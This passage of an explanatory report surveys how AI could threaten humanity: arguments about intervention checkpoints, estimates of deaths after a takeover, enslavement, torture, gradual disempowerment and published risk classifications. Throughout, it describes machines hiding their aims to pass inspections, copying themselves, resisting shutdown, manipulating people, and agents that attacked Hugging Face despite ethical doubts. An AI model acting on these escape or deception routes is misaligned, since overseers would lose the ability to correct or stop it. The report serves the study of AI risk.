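Other critics argue that people would have many chances to intervene before a superintelligence could threaten humanity. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, people would have to build the superintelligence, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off.

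Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would want to preserve them, much as people need plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected people to turn the computers off. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, though mainly because malicious people might misuse it.

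Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into systems. It would also foresee an attempt to switch it off, and could copy itself elsewhere or make itself so useful to power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos.

However, much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, just as Warwick's machines dominated because he had equated intelligence with the power to dominate. Even a brilliant hacker has to wait for somebody to build a chip factory, and manipulating people takes time, during which some of them may notice. The checkpoints are more reliable against the moderately powerful machines in Salib and Goldstein's game than against a machine with no practical limits, though those weaker machines could still meet Sotala's lower threshold.

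Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence. But people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and agree not to build it. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, researchers poorly understand how these systems work internally, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, no leading laboratory paused.

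That refusal came before any major accident, so it is limited evidence of how companies or governments would behave after one. Carlsmith expects serious failures to bring product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He notes that nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have largely avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

Having many checkpoints adds little protection if they would all fail for the same reason. If each of five checkpoints independently had an even chance of stopping a dangerous machine, the machine would get past all five only about 3% of the time. But a system that hid its aims well enough to pass one inspection might pass them all, and a company desperate to beat a rival might ignore every warning.

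### How far the abilities had come by 2026

The International AI Safety Report, which an expert panel led by Bengio published in February 2026, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control permanently. It also found that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured rapid progress in their ability to hack.

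AI systems have progressed unevenly toward meeting RAND's requirements. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed that they can break into a company's computers. Controlling chemical factories or biological laboratories for long enough to kill everyone is much harder, and nothing in the incident came close to it. The ability to keep running without people seems furthest away, because human workers still build the chips, run the power stations and repair the machines that every AI system depends on.

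## Extinction, enslavement, torture and displacement as outcomes

Once machines could run power stations and chip factories without human workers, people's fate would depend on the machines' goals. A takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against people's will, could leave everyone dead or most people alive but powerless. People could also lose control without a takeover.

Any of the four motives could lead to extinction. An indifferent machine might ruin the planet as a side effect, and a machine in a conflict over means might kill people to win. A spiteful machine might simply want people dead, and one like Metzinger's might end humanity out of pity.

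### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would drive them extinct. He is replying to readers who expect it to leave humanity alone.

Plants and animals contain energy, and burning them would let the machine expand a little sooner. Because the universe is expanding, an earlier start would bring more galaxies within reach. The machine could also draw on asteroids and the sun, which hold far more energy, and still take anything else that yields more energy than collecting it uses. If it surrounds the sun with collectors, the Earth will freeze. People who have built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thinks the machine would find it easier to take them apart than to watch them forever.

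People have not killed all the cows, but Soares says this is partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and those that remain survive because some people like them. A machine that liked people might spare them too, but Soares thinks that giving a machine even a slight concern for people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

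Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment on Soares's essay that the chance of a takeover killing billions of people was nearer to 50% than 99%, mainly because the machine would give up so little by sparing them. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, and he guessed that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people would pay much more than that for things they barely care about, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Training is messy, so a machine might well have some slight regard for the species that built it.

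If sparing people takes so few resources, a slight preference in either direction would determine whether they survive. Christiano therefore thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of mass death than several others. AIs at war with one another might be unable to risk even a few days' delay to spare people. A weak AI might kill people to gain control or to carry out a threat. A machine might have a goal that conflicts with people's survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre, or it might dislike them.

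Soares answered that he doesn't expect long wars between AIs, because he thinks a single AI could win quickly. He thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something resembling people. But he expects such a machine to replace people with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them. Someone who wanted to preserve nature might similarly redesign it to remove animals' suffering. Much of the dispute is thus about the premise of Soares's essay, that the machine is completely indifferent, which Christiano doubts.

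Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. On average, he expects about half of the people now living to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. The average includes some outcomes in which almost everybody dies and some in which almost nobody does.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
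|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% die on average, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill people or remake them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Industrial expansion could kill people by boiling the oceans or by using up the biosphere for energy and materials. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that everyone would die if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. But he sees an 85% chance of at least a small motive, either because the AIs care a little themselves or because someone else, such as aliens they meet later, would offer them something in return for keeping people alive. He sees a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to wait, or might be racing one another. They might also neglect to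 do it, as people and companies often neglect tasks that take little effort but matter very little to them. That gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Further adjustments raise the chance that most people survive the expansion to about 75%.

Greenblatt calls the notes very speculative. The 85% is especially open to doubt, and one commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in the same calculation gives 12%.

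The strength of a machine's motive to spare people also matters. The same reader thinks a machine would spare people if it counted each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it could use as a gain of 1,000. By that count, eight billion deaths are as bad as losing eight million stars. But suppose the machine could reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. If sparing people meant giving up even a trillionth of those stars, it would lose 100 million, so it would let people die. It would spare them only if that meant giving up fewer than eight million stars, or if it valued each extra star less as it gained more.

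Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had ethical doubts, which suggest the kind of slight concern Christiano has in mind, although the doubts rarely stopped them. But those agents believed they might fail the whole task if they held back, whereas a victorious machine might give up a billionth of what it wanted by sparing humanity. A concern too weak to hold back the agents might still be enough to make such a machine spare us, but nobody has tested this.

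Even people whom the machine spared might not last long. Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would take the fewest resources if the machine kept copies of their minds in a computer or housed them in a shelter on a ruined Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a machine that moves into space and leaves a guardian behind to stop people from building another AI or space weapons. Life might at first go on much as before, but without advanced AI people would find it harder to control engineered diseases, and if they could not leave the Earth they could not build an effective defence against asteroids.

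### Why enslavement would probably be brief

A machine has a practical reason to enslave people only while it can overpower them but still needs their work. Turchin and Denkenberger expect this period to be short, because a young AI would soon master nanotechnology. Until then, it might enslave only the few people it needed to build its first infrastructure, perhaps by infecting their brains with a virus that permanently damaged their autonomy.

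Suppose a captive worker produces 10 units a day and needs 4 for food and guards, which leaves the machine 6. A robot produces the same amount but needs only 1. The 4 units that keep the worker alive could run four robots, which would produce 40. Once the machine can build enough robots, keeping the worker reduces its output. Soares likewise writes that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

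The argument depends on how quickly robots improve. Turchin and Denkenberger also think AI could conceivably remain at roughly human level for a long time, because of technical difficulties or a permanent ban. In that case a machine could depend on human workers for decades. But it might do better to pay them, since slaves would have good reason to sabotage the factories it needs.

Lasting captivity is more likely to come from other motives. A spiteful machine might keep slaves after they had stopped being useful, and one that disapproved of people's character might keep them under control to reform them. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine a machine that keeps people in jail-like conditions to protect them from injury, so that they live like pets or children.

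### Torture, and suffering on a larger scale

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a military computer called AM has killed everyone except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years. AM hates humanity because its builders gave it a mind but no freedom to use it. It has made its prisoners almost immortal and stops them from killing themselves. When they find a way to kill one another, AM turns the survivor into a shapeless creature that cannot harm itself.

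Of the four motives, spite best explains AM's behaviour. AM tortures the last five people for a century and gains only their pain. An indifferent machine would have let them die, and one that killed people to remove a threat would have had no reason to keep hurting them. Metzinger's machine would have wanted to end their suffering. A machine that condemned humanity on moral grounds could act similarly to AM only if it also believed in punishment without limit.

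Turchin and Denkenberger mention Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" when they discuss machines deliberately programmed to be evil, and add that such a machine might upgrade people so that they could suffer more. The builders of AM, the computer in the story, wanted it to fight their enemies and did not program it to be evil.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which writers on the subject usually take to mean far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. What AM does to its five victims is terrible, but it is too small in scale to count. An s-risk doesn't require a machine like AM, but the victims might have to be digital minds, because a machine could copy those in enormous numbers. The Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, helped to introduce the idea.

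A machine might cause suffering as a means to something else. People keep billions of farm animals in poor conditions because they want cheap meat, not because they hate the animals. A machine might likewise run vast numbers of simulated minds to do its work or to help it predict people's behaviour. If those minds could feel pain, the total suffering could be enormous even though the machine had no interest in causing it. Bostrom called one form of this "mind crime".

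Threats between AIs are another possible cause of torture. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if one AI cares about people, an indifferent rival can blackmail it by threatening them. If the caring AI would give up 30 units of resources to protect people from torture, its rival can demand almost that much. The rival gains nothing from the torture, but might carry out the threat to make its next one credible. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, but thinks it would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Giving an AI good values does not remove the danger, because the blackmail depends on someone powerful caring about people. An AI that reliably refused to give in to blackmail would give its rivals less reason to try it.

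A machine whose goal narrowly missed human values could also cause suffering. A universe of paperclips would contain nobody who could suffer, but a machine that valued the number of people alive and ignored how they felt might fill the universe with miserable people. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a machine that learns human values from the most popular television series, which might be *Game of Thrones*, and builds a "paradise" full of killing and torture. Such cases are a reason to worry about partial success in alignment, although a machine that came close to human values might instead get the important parts right and create a very good world. Greenblatt expects such goals, if they went wrong, to be much less bad than a deliberate attempt to maximise suffering.

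Roko's basilisk is the best-known story about a machine that uses torture as a threat. In 2010 Roko, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, suggested that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but had not done enough to help create it. Fear of the punishment would give people a reason to help now. Turchin and Denkenberger describe this as "acausal" blackmail, because the machine cannot send a message into the past and people can only predict what it will do.

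Most people who have examined the argument reject it. Once the machine exists, torturing anyone cannot make it exist sooner, so the torture would achieve nothing. A defender could reply that the machine might follow a general rule of punishing people who did not help, because the rule gives them a reason to help. But the rule would work only if people predicted it correctly and gave in, and Turchin and Denkenberger think the scenario cannot happen unless many people take it seriously. A machine that punishes people who did help is also just as easy to imagine, and there is no good reason to fear one more than the other.

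### Losing control without a fight

People could lose control of the world even if no machine attacked them and every AI system did what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. People influence these institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people's labour, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. If AI replaced that labour, this reason would disappear, and people's open influence would weaken too.

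The process might begin in the economy. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. A woman can buy coffee because somebody pays her to work and because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not be good evidence that workers were safe.

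Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of it that serves people falls from 100% to 20%. People are then twice as rich as before but direct only a fifth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 1%, people have a tenth of what they had, and other users may outbid them for land and energy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs although the economy as a whole is very rich.

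Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government to a rentier state, which is funded by sources such as oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and prevented protests.

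The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. But Norway also taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to run the state, so it doesn't show that democracy would survive if a government no longer needed its people at all.

Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems passed on to each other might survive them. As an early and fairly harmless example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney were included in later models' training data. A few lines of prompting can make other companies' models behave similarly.

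Fixing one part of the problem may make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would not starve when they lost their jobs, but they would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them. Meanwhile, companies that profited from replacing people could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible and might end in extinction. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in a way that led to its extinction, for example through pollution or the exhaustion of resources.

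### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Christiano described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, which is often not quite what they want. A school system, for example, might raise test scores every year without children learning more. Christiano also thought that training could produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, and that these might eventually dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. His account is closer to the usual story of hostile machines because some of his machines seek power, whereas the decline Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only competition between firms and between states.

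*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a broader distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, that causes extinction or permanently damages humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

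Her example of an accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system plans the collapse or could have caused it.

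Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most of the world recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. She also considers the objection that the process would be too complex to predict. She answers that the real world is complex too, and that regulators could watch for warning signs in each sector, as they already do in finance.

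Her scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues are both gradual, but hers ends with the breakdown of the systems that people depend on, while in theirs the economy and the state may work better than ever, though no longer for people. Someone who looked only for signs of breakdown would miss the second danger.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for relying too much on technology to explain events. In both, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. He argues that people respond to what they think is coming. If customers believe that a bank will fail, for example, they withdraw their money and may cause it to fail. Expectations about AI could similarly create political movements and conflicts well before AI can replace most people. He calls such a rupture a "social singularity".

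This is a fair criticism of the idea that current trends will continue, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies and states would have growing incentive and power to overcome the resistance. The disagreement therefore depends partly on timing, since a general strike is a serious threat only while employers need workers. Jedlička's argument makes a quiet decline seem less likely, but it doesn't make the future look safer, because he expects the resistance itself to cause major disruption.

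### Whether displacement counts as hostility

Displacement can happen without any of the four motives. Firms and governments could bring it about by pursuing profit and security, and some people might promote it because they think machines should succeed us. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Displacement is not hostile in itself, since it can happen without anyone directing it against people.

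Displacement can become hostile. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that comes to treat human decisions as a security risk and its citizens as threats. If people then tried to regain control and AI systems used force to stop them, the result would be a conflict over means, after people had lost most of their bargaining power.

Displacement therefore belongs among these scenarios because of its effect on people rather than the machines' motives. Leaving it out would also exclude Butler's 1863 letter, in which useful, well-meaning machines become humanity's masters without attacking anyone. But displacement calls for different precautions, because it could happen even if every AI system passed a test for hostile motives.

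## How the published classifications sort these scenarios

Different scenarios call for different precautions, so writers on AI risk have drawn up classifications to find overlooked dangers and decide who should act on them. Most classifications group scenarios by what went wrong or who was responsible, because engineers and governments can address both. Hardly any group them by the machine's goal, so a machine that aims to harm people often falls into the same category as one that harms them only to take their land.

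### How a project fails

Bostrom's list in *Superintelligence* (2014) is the shortest. It covers what he calls malignant failures, in which a project to build a superintelligence fails so badly that nobody can try again. A project has to succeed in most respects before it can fail this way, because people can switch off and repair a weak machine.

He describes three modes. In perverse instantiation, the machine achieves its literal goal in a way its makers didn't want. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In infrastructure profusion, the machine turns everything within reach into equipment for its goal, as the paperclip maximiser does. The third mode is mind crime, the mistreatment of simulated minds that can suffer.

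None of the machines on this list wishes anyone harm, which fits Bostrom's view that indifference is the main danger. The list does not cover Čapek's robots or AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story. It covers Skynet only if Skynet is still carrying out an order to remove threats.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classified AI systems by when and why they become dangerous. The cause may be deliberate action, a mistake, the system's environment or the system's own changes to itself. Each cause can operate before or after the system is deployed, which gives eight categories.

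| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds robot soldiers, or a programmer sabotages the code | A hacker reverses the system's goal, or activists free it from a laboratory |
| By mistake | Designers give it the wrong goals, or base it on the brain of a flawed human being | It misunderstands an order, or kills people to protect itself |
| Environment | Astronomers extract an AI from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a single bit in its memory |
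| Independently | An AI that improves itself becomes self-aware and adopts its own goals | It removes its built-in friendliness, or stops pretending to be harmless |

Yampolskiy sorts systems by how and when they became dangerous, so machines that behave the same way can fall into different categories. He puts a reversed goal, such as causing cancer instead of curing it, under deliberate action after deployment, because he imagines a hacker making the change. But OpenAI reversed GPT-2's objective by mistake before deployment, and a cosmic ray could in principle reverse a finished system's goal. The distinction helps with prevention because different causes need different safeguards.

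Yampolskiy considers rebellion by a self-aware machine "probably the least likely path" to a dangerous AI, but he gives no probability. The claim is harder to accept because he also calls self-improvement one of the most likely routes to superintelligence, and warns that a self-improving system could become self-aware and pursue its own goals at humanity's expense. Both statements can be true if such a system would usually do harm for some other reason, such as its growing need for resources.

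He thinks the most dangerous machine is one made malevolent on purpose, because its maker can include every other kind of fault. Such a machine would be meant to do harm, so it isn't open to the objection, raised by some critics of AI safety research, that the predicted dangers are side effects that finished systems may never have. This is a good argument about how bad a deliberate design could be, but it doesn't establish how often anyone will attempt one.

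Yampolskiy usually uses "malevolent" to mean harmful in effect, whether or not the machine is spiteful. Sometimes the effect is harmful only from one side's point of view. He suggests that people in the West might call an AI malevolent if it enforced Sharia law for Islamic State exactly as its designers intended, and that Islamic State might say the same of an AI that enforced liberal democracy.

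### The machine's power and the agent responsible

Turchin and Denkenberger classify a catastrophe by how powerful the machine is and which agent is responsible. A machine's power tends to grow with time, so people can use its level to estimate how long they have to prepare. They can use the responsible agent to help decide whom to watch or regulate. The levels run from narrow AI through "young AI", which still has to fight for its survival, to a mature AI that rules the Earth or the galaxy. The agents include careless programmers, terrorists, companies that gamble for profit, AIs with the wrong goals and AIs that serve malevolent people. They also include groups whose members each act sensibly but produce a disaster together, as in an arms race.

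The paperclip maximiser is the classification's standard example of a mature AI with the wrong goals. The classification puts a similar machine, which measures happiness by counting smiles and covers the universe with printed ones, in a separate category for AIs that misinterpret human values. "Evil AI" is a mature machine that serves malevolent people. An automated economy that no longer needs humans is much less advanced than these machines, and falls under the interaction of many agents.

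By drawing up this grid, Turchin and Denkenberger found dangers they thought others had neglected. One is a computer virus with enough narrow intelligence to trick people and spread to many kinds of hardware. Another is a ruling superintelligence that stops working, along with every system it controls.

A machine with the wrong goals passes through several cells of the grid as it grows. It may kill people to win control, use their atoms as material while it is still in hiding, and make paperclips on a large scale only once it rules. Its reason for harming people shifts from conflict over means towards indifference. Classifying the machine only by its final goal would miss this shift, because that goal never changes.

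Turchin and Denkenberger accept that accidents usually have several causes, but argue that one is normally the main cause and that prevention should concentrate on it. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, for example, they thought the clearest need was software that recognised pedestrians better. This approach works less well for displacement, because each firm and government contributes only a little. Turchin and Denkenberger recommend society-wide measures for such cases, which is reasonable but gives no particular agent much to do.

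### Technical causes

In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind produced a classification for alignment researchers, who need to know which technical fault to work on. It sorts scenarios by the technical cause of misalignment and the path from there to an existential catastrophe, according to *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*. Their companion piece, *Threat Model Literature Review*, applies the classification to ten accounts of how AI could ruin humanity's future.

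The two technical causes are specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed reward, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns the wrong goal from a sound reward. Either or both can lead to catastrophe, when misaligned systems seek power or when many systems interact badly.

Eight of the ten accounts, including Carlsmith's, end in power-seeking. The other two are a story by Andrew Critch about a fully automated economy and the part of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* about pursuing whatever is easy to measure.

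Rohin Shah's account, one of the eight, shows why the paperclip maximiser belongs among the power-seekers. Suppose a system ranks three plans by how many extra paperclips each would produce. It could type nonsense for ever, which would produce none. It could order a million with its designer's money, after which the designer would notice and switch it off. Or it could obey people while secretly looking for a way to copy itself to other computers and take control. This plan ranks highest because it would eventually produce an astronomical number. Kenton and colleagues object that the third plan is much more complicated than the others, so a real system may be less likely to find it, though they add that many dangerous plans are simple to describe.

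*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* calls the classification inadequate because some of the accounts need finer distinctions between technical causes. Spite is hard to classify because it could come from a flawed reward or a wrongly learned goal. Rewarding an agent for beating its rival may be a flaw in the reward, while an agent that comes to value revenge for its own sake may have learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. If either agent took over the world and then tortured people, the label "power-seeking" would leave out the torture.

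Displacement is also hard to classify. *Threat Model Literature Review* reports an objection to Critch's story, that an automated economy would no longer threaten humanity's existence if each AI system did what its user wanted. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even then. If they are right, displacement can happen without any technical cause of misalignment, so a classification based on such causes would leave it out.

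### Who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts scenarios by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody in particular is responsible | In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market |
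| 2. The effect is bigger than the makers expected | A company creates artificial hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks |
| 3. The effect is worse than the makers expected | An email assistant learns that people use its suggestions more when it makes them anxious |
| 4. The makers do not care | A company keeps a profitable system running although employees warn that it may harm users |
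| 5. Criminals use AI as a weapon | Someone adapts delivery drones to carry explosives |
| 6. States use AI as a weapon | Armies use drones for mass killing |

Critch and Russell point out that a classification can cover every possible case and still be useless, for example if it sorts disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. A useful classification has to reveal new risks or suggest ways of reducing them.

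Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy's matrix assumes a system's creators share a single intention, so it leaves out harm that arises when many systems with different purposes interact. The first type in their own classification covers this kind of harm. Their main example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, though nobody planned this and no single company could have prevented it.

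Critch and Russell's fourth type, "willful indifference", refers to indifferent companies, not indifferent machines. None of the six types depends on the machine's goals. Under the third type, they mention that a system trained to please its user has a reason to stop the user from turning it off. Skynet would probably go there too, as a product that turned out worse than its makers expected. That classification helps in deciding who should have tested Skynet, but not in negotiating with it.

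The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers have collected from published classifications, allows for intentions in machines. Its editors code each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent and timing, and they count a harm as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. A paperclip maximiser expects people to die and goes ahead, so the deaths it causes count as intentional under this definition, as do those caused by AM.

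Regulators and companies tend to sort these scenarios by the kind of danger. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities in similar areas. Motive matters little for these tests, because a pathogen is equally deadly whether a cult or a machine releases it.

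*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* draws a broader division, between AI agents that seek power and AI that makes some other catastrophe more likely, for example by speeding up the development of a dangerous technology. Most of the famous stories belong in the first group, though a machine that tortured people for its own satisfaction would be there only because it had sought power.

### Who meant to kill

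*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) deals only with omnicide, the killing of all or almost all human beings. It sorts omnicides into five categories, in this order: unintentional, intended by a state, intended by another institution, intended by individuals, and intended by an AI. The categories cover every omnicide, and a scenario that fits more than one goes only into the first that it fits.

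A story illustrates each category. In one, states give fleets of drones fixed rules for retaliation, and a border violation escalates into a world war. In another, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after developing a private vaccine for its employees. In a third, small groups rehearse murdering humanity in simulated worlds until they have removed every flaw from the plan.

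Some members of these groups want to punish humanity for genocide or for damaging the environment, some want to give AI a fresh start without human flaws, and some want to end human suffering. Others want to feel the power of killing everyone. The first three motives resemble moral judgements a machine might reach, but Critch and Tsimerman attribute them only to people. The AI in their last story wants to survive and to keep its businesses profitable.

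Their first and last stories make the notion of intent unclear. In the first, classed as unintentional, robots gain legal rights, take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels. People protest, some violently, and superior machines kill the violent ones "as pests". Most of the rest starve. In the last, classed as intentional killing by AI, two AI systems seize power and win a war with the help of human allies. They keep the survivors comfortable for a while, then harvest them and the rest of the biosphere for fuel and building material.

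Critch and Tsimerman write that nobody in the unintentional story has the goal of killing human beings, though its machines kill protesters on purpose. They also borrow a principle from homicide law that deaths count as intentional if they result from an attempt to kill only some of the victims. One could defend their classification by saying that the starvation does not result from the attacks on protesters. But the harvest in the other story is also a by-product of industry, and those machines no more want people to die than a logging company wants trees to die.

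The last story might count as intentional because of the war, or because machines cannot use people as fuel without killing them. Either way, an "intent to kill" includes killing as a means to something else. A machine that burned people for energy would therefore share a category with one that killed them out of hatred, although only the first would have a reason to stop if a better fuel were available.

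Critch and Tsimerman also restrict their classification to killing. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, partly because it is less abrupt, and apologise in case this is a moral failing. Their classification would therefore exclude Metzinger's machine if it ended humanity by making everyone infertile. It would also exclude the decline in births that was already under way in *R.U.R.* before the robots revolted.

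### Five cases under four classifications

The published schemes explicitly classify only some of the best-known cases. Turchin and Denkenberger classify the paperclip maximiser and the automated economy, and cite Ellison's story. The production web is a form of displacement. For the other entries below, this report applies each scheme's definitions.

| Case | Yampolskiy | Turchin and Denkenberger | *TASRA* | Critch and Tsimerman |
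|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Independently, after deployment | Human-level AI with the wrong goals | Worse than expected | Intentional, by AI |
| Skynet | Independently, after deployment | Young AI with the wrong goals | Worse than expected | Intentional, by AI |
| Paperclip maximiser | By mistake, before deployment | Mature AI with the wrong goals | Bigger than expected | Intentional if it harvests people, unintentional if they starve |
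| AM, Ellison's computer | Independently, after deployment | Mature AI serving malevolent people | Worse than expected | Intentional, by AI |
| Gradual displacement | No clear cell | Narrow AI, interaction of many agents | Nobody in particular responsible | Unintentional if almost everyone dies, otherwise outside the scheme |

Skynet and AM have the same entry in three of the four columns, although Skynet may be acting in self-defence and AM tortures its victims out of hatred. Their entries in the other column differ partly because Turchin and Denkenberger treat AM as a machine programmed to be evil, which it was not. If they corrected this, they would class AM with the paperclip maximiser as a mature AI with the wrong goals, and it would differ from Skynet only in power.

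None of the four schemes classifies scenarios by whether the machine would keep harming people if it gained nothing else by it. That distinction would separate AM from the paperclip maximiser and from a Skynet acting in self-defence.

Several other entries are debatable. Yampolskiy counts robot soldiers as machines that are dangerous on purpose, and armies used AM, Skynet and many of Čapek's robots, so all three could move to that row of his matrix. The factory in *R.U.R.* also gave Radius an improved brain, which would be a design mistake if it caused the revolt. The factory's managers kept selling robots after human births had stopped, which looks like the fourth type in *TASRA*, makers who do not care.

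*TASRA*'s classification helps with the paperclip maximiser. A manufacturer who bought such a machine would expect it to affect one factory, so the disaster comes from the scale of its effect. Critch and Russell therefore suggest that AI systems should predict and limit their own impact. Displacement also fits naturally into their scheme, but not into Yampolskiy's, because he asks how a particular system became dangerous. He mentions that harmless AIs might be dangerous as a group, but treats unemployment caused by machines as a mild danger.

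In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) code each failure by its consequences, the degree of human intention behind it, how hard it would be to prevent, and the stage of development at which it arose. They code the *Terminator* film series as both negligent and intentional, preventable only with great difficulty, and arising from both the original concept and operation, with physical and financial harm as the consequences. *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a computer imprisons humanity to end conflict, has the same codes except that its consequence is mental harm.

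Scott and Yampolskiy have a code for malicious failures but do not use it for Skynet, presumably because the code refers to human malice. They admit that judgements of intention and preventability are partly subjective. Recording consequences separately is still an advantage because it distinguishes a machine that kills people from one that locks them up. They observe that a superintelligence could keep its slaves in perfect physical health but the worst possible emotional state.

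### Which scenarios researchers thought likely

A scenario can appear in a classification without being likely. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 to find out which scenarios they took most seriously, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among six options. These were a superintelligence that takes control in pursuit of its own goals, two scenarios from Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, war, other misuse of AI, and "other scenarios".

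The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". So the researchers as a group did not consider any named scenario much more likely than the others, and many thought the most prominent scenarios left out something important.

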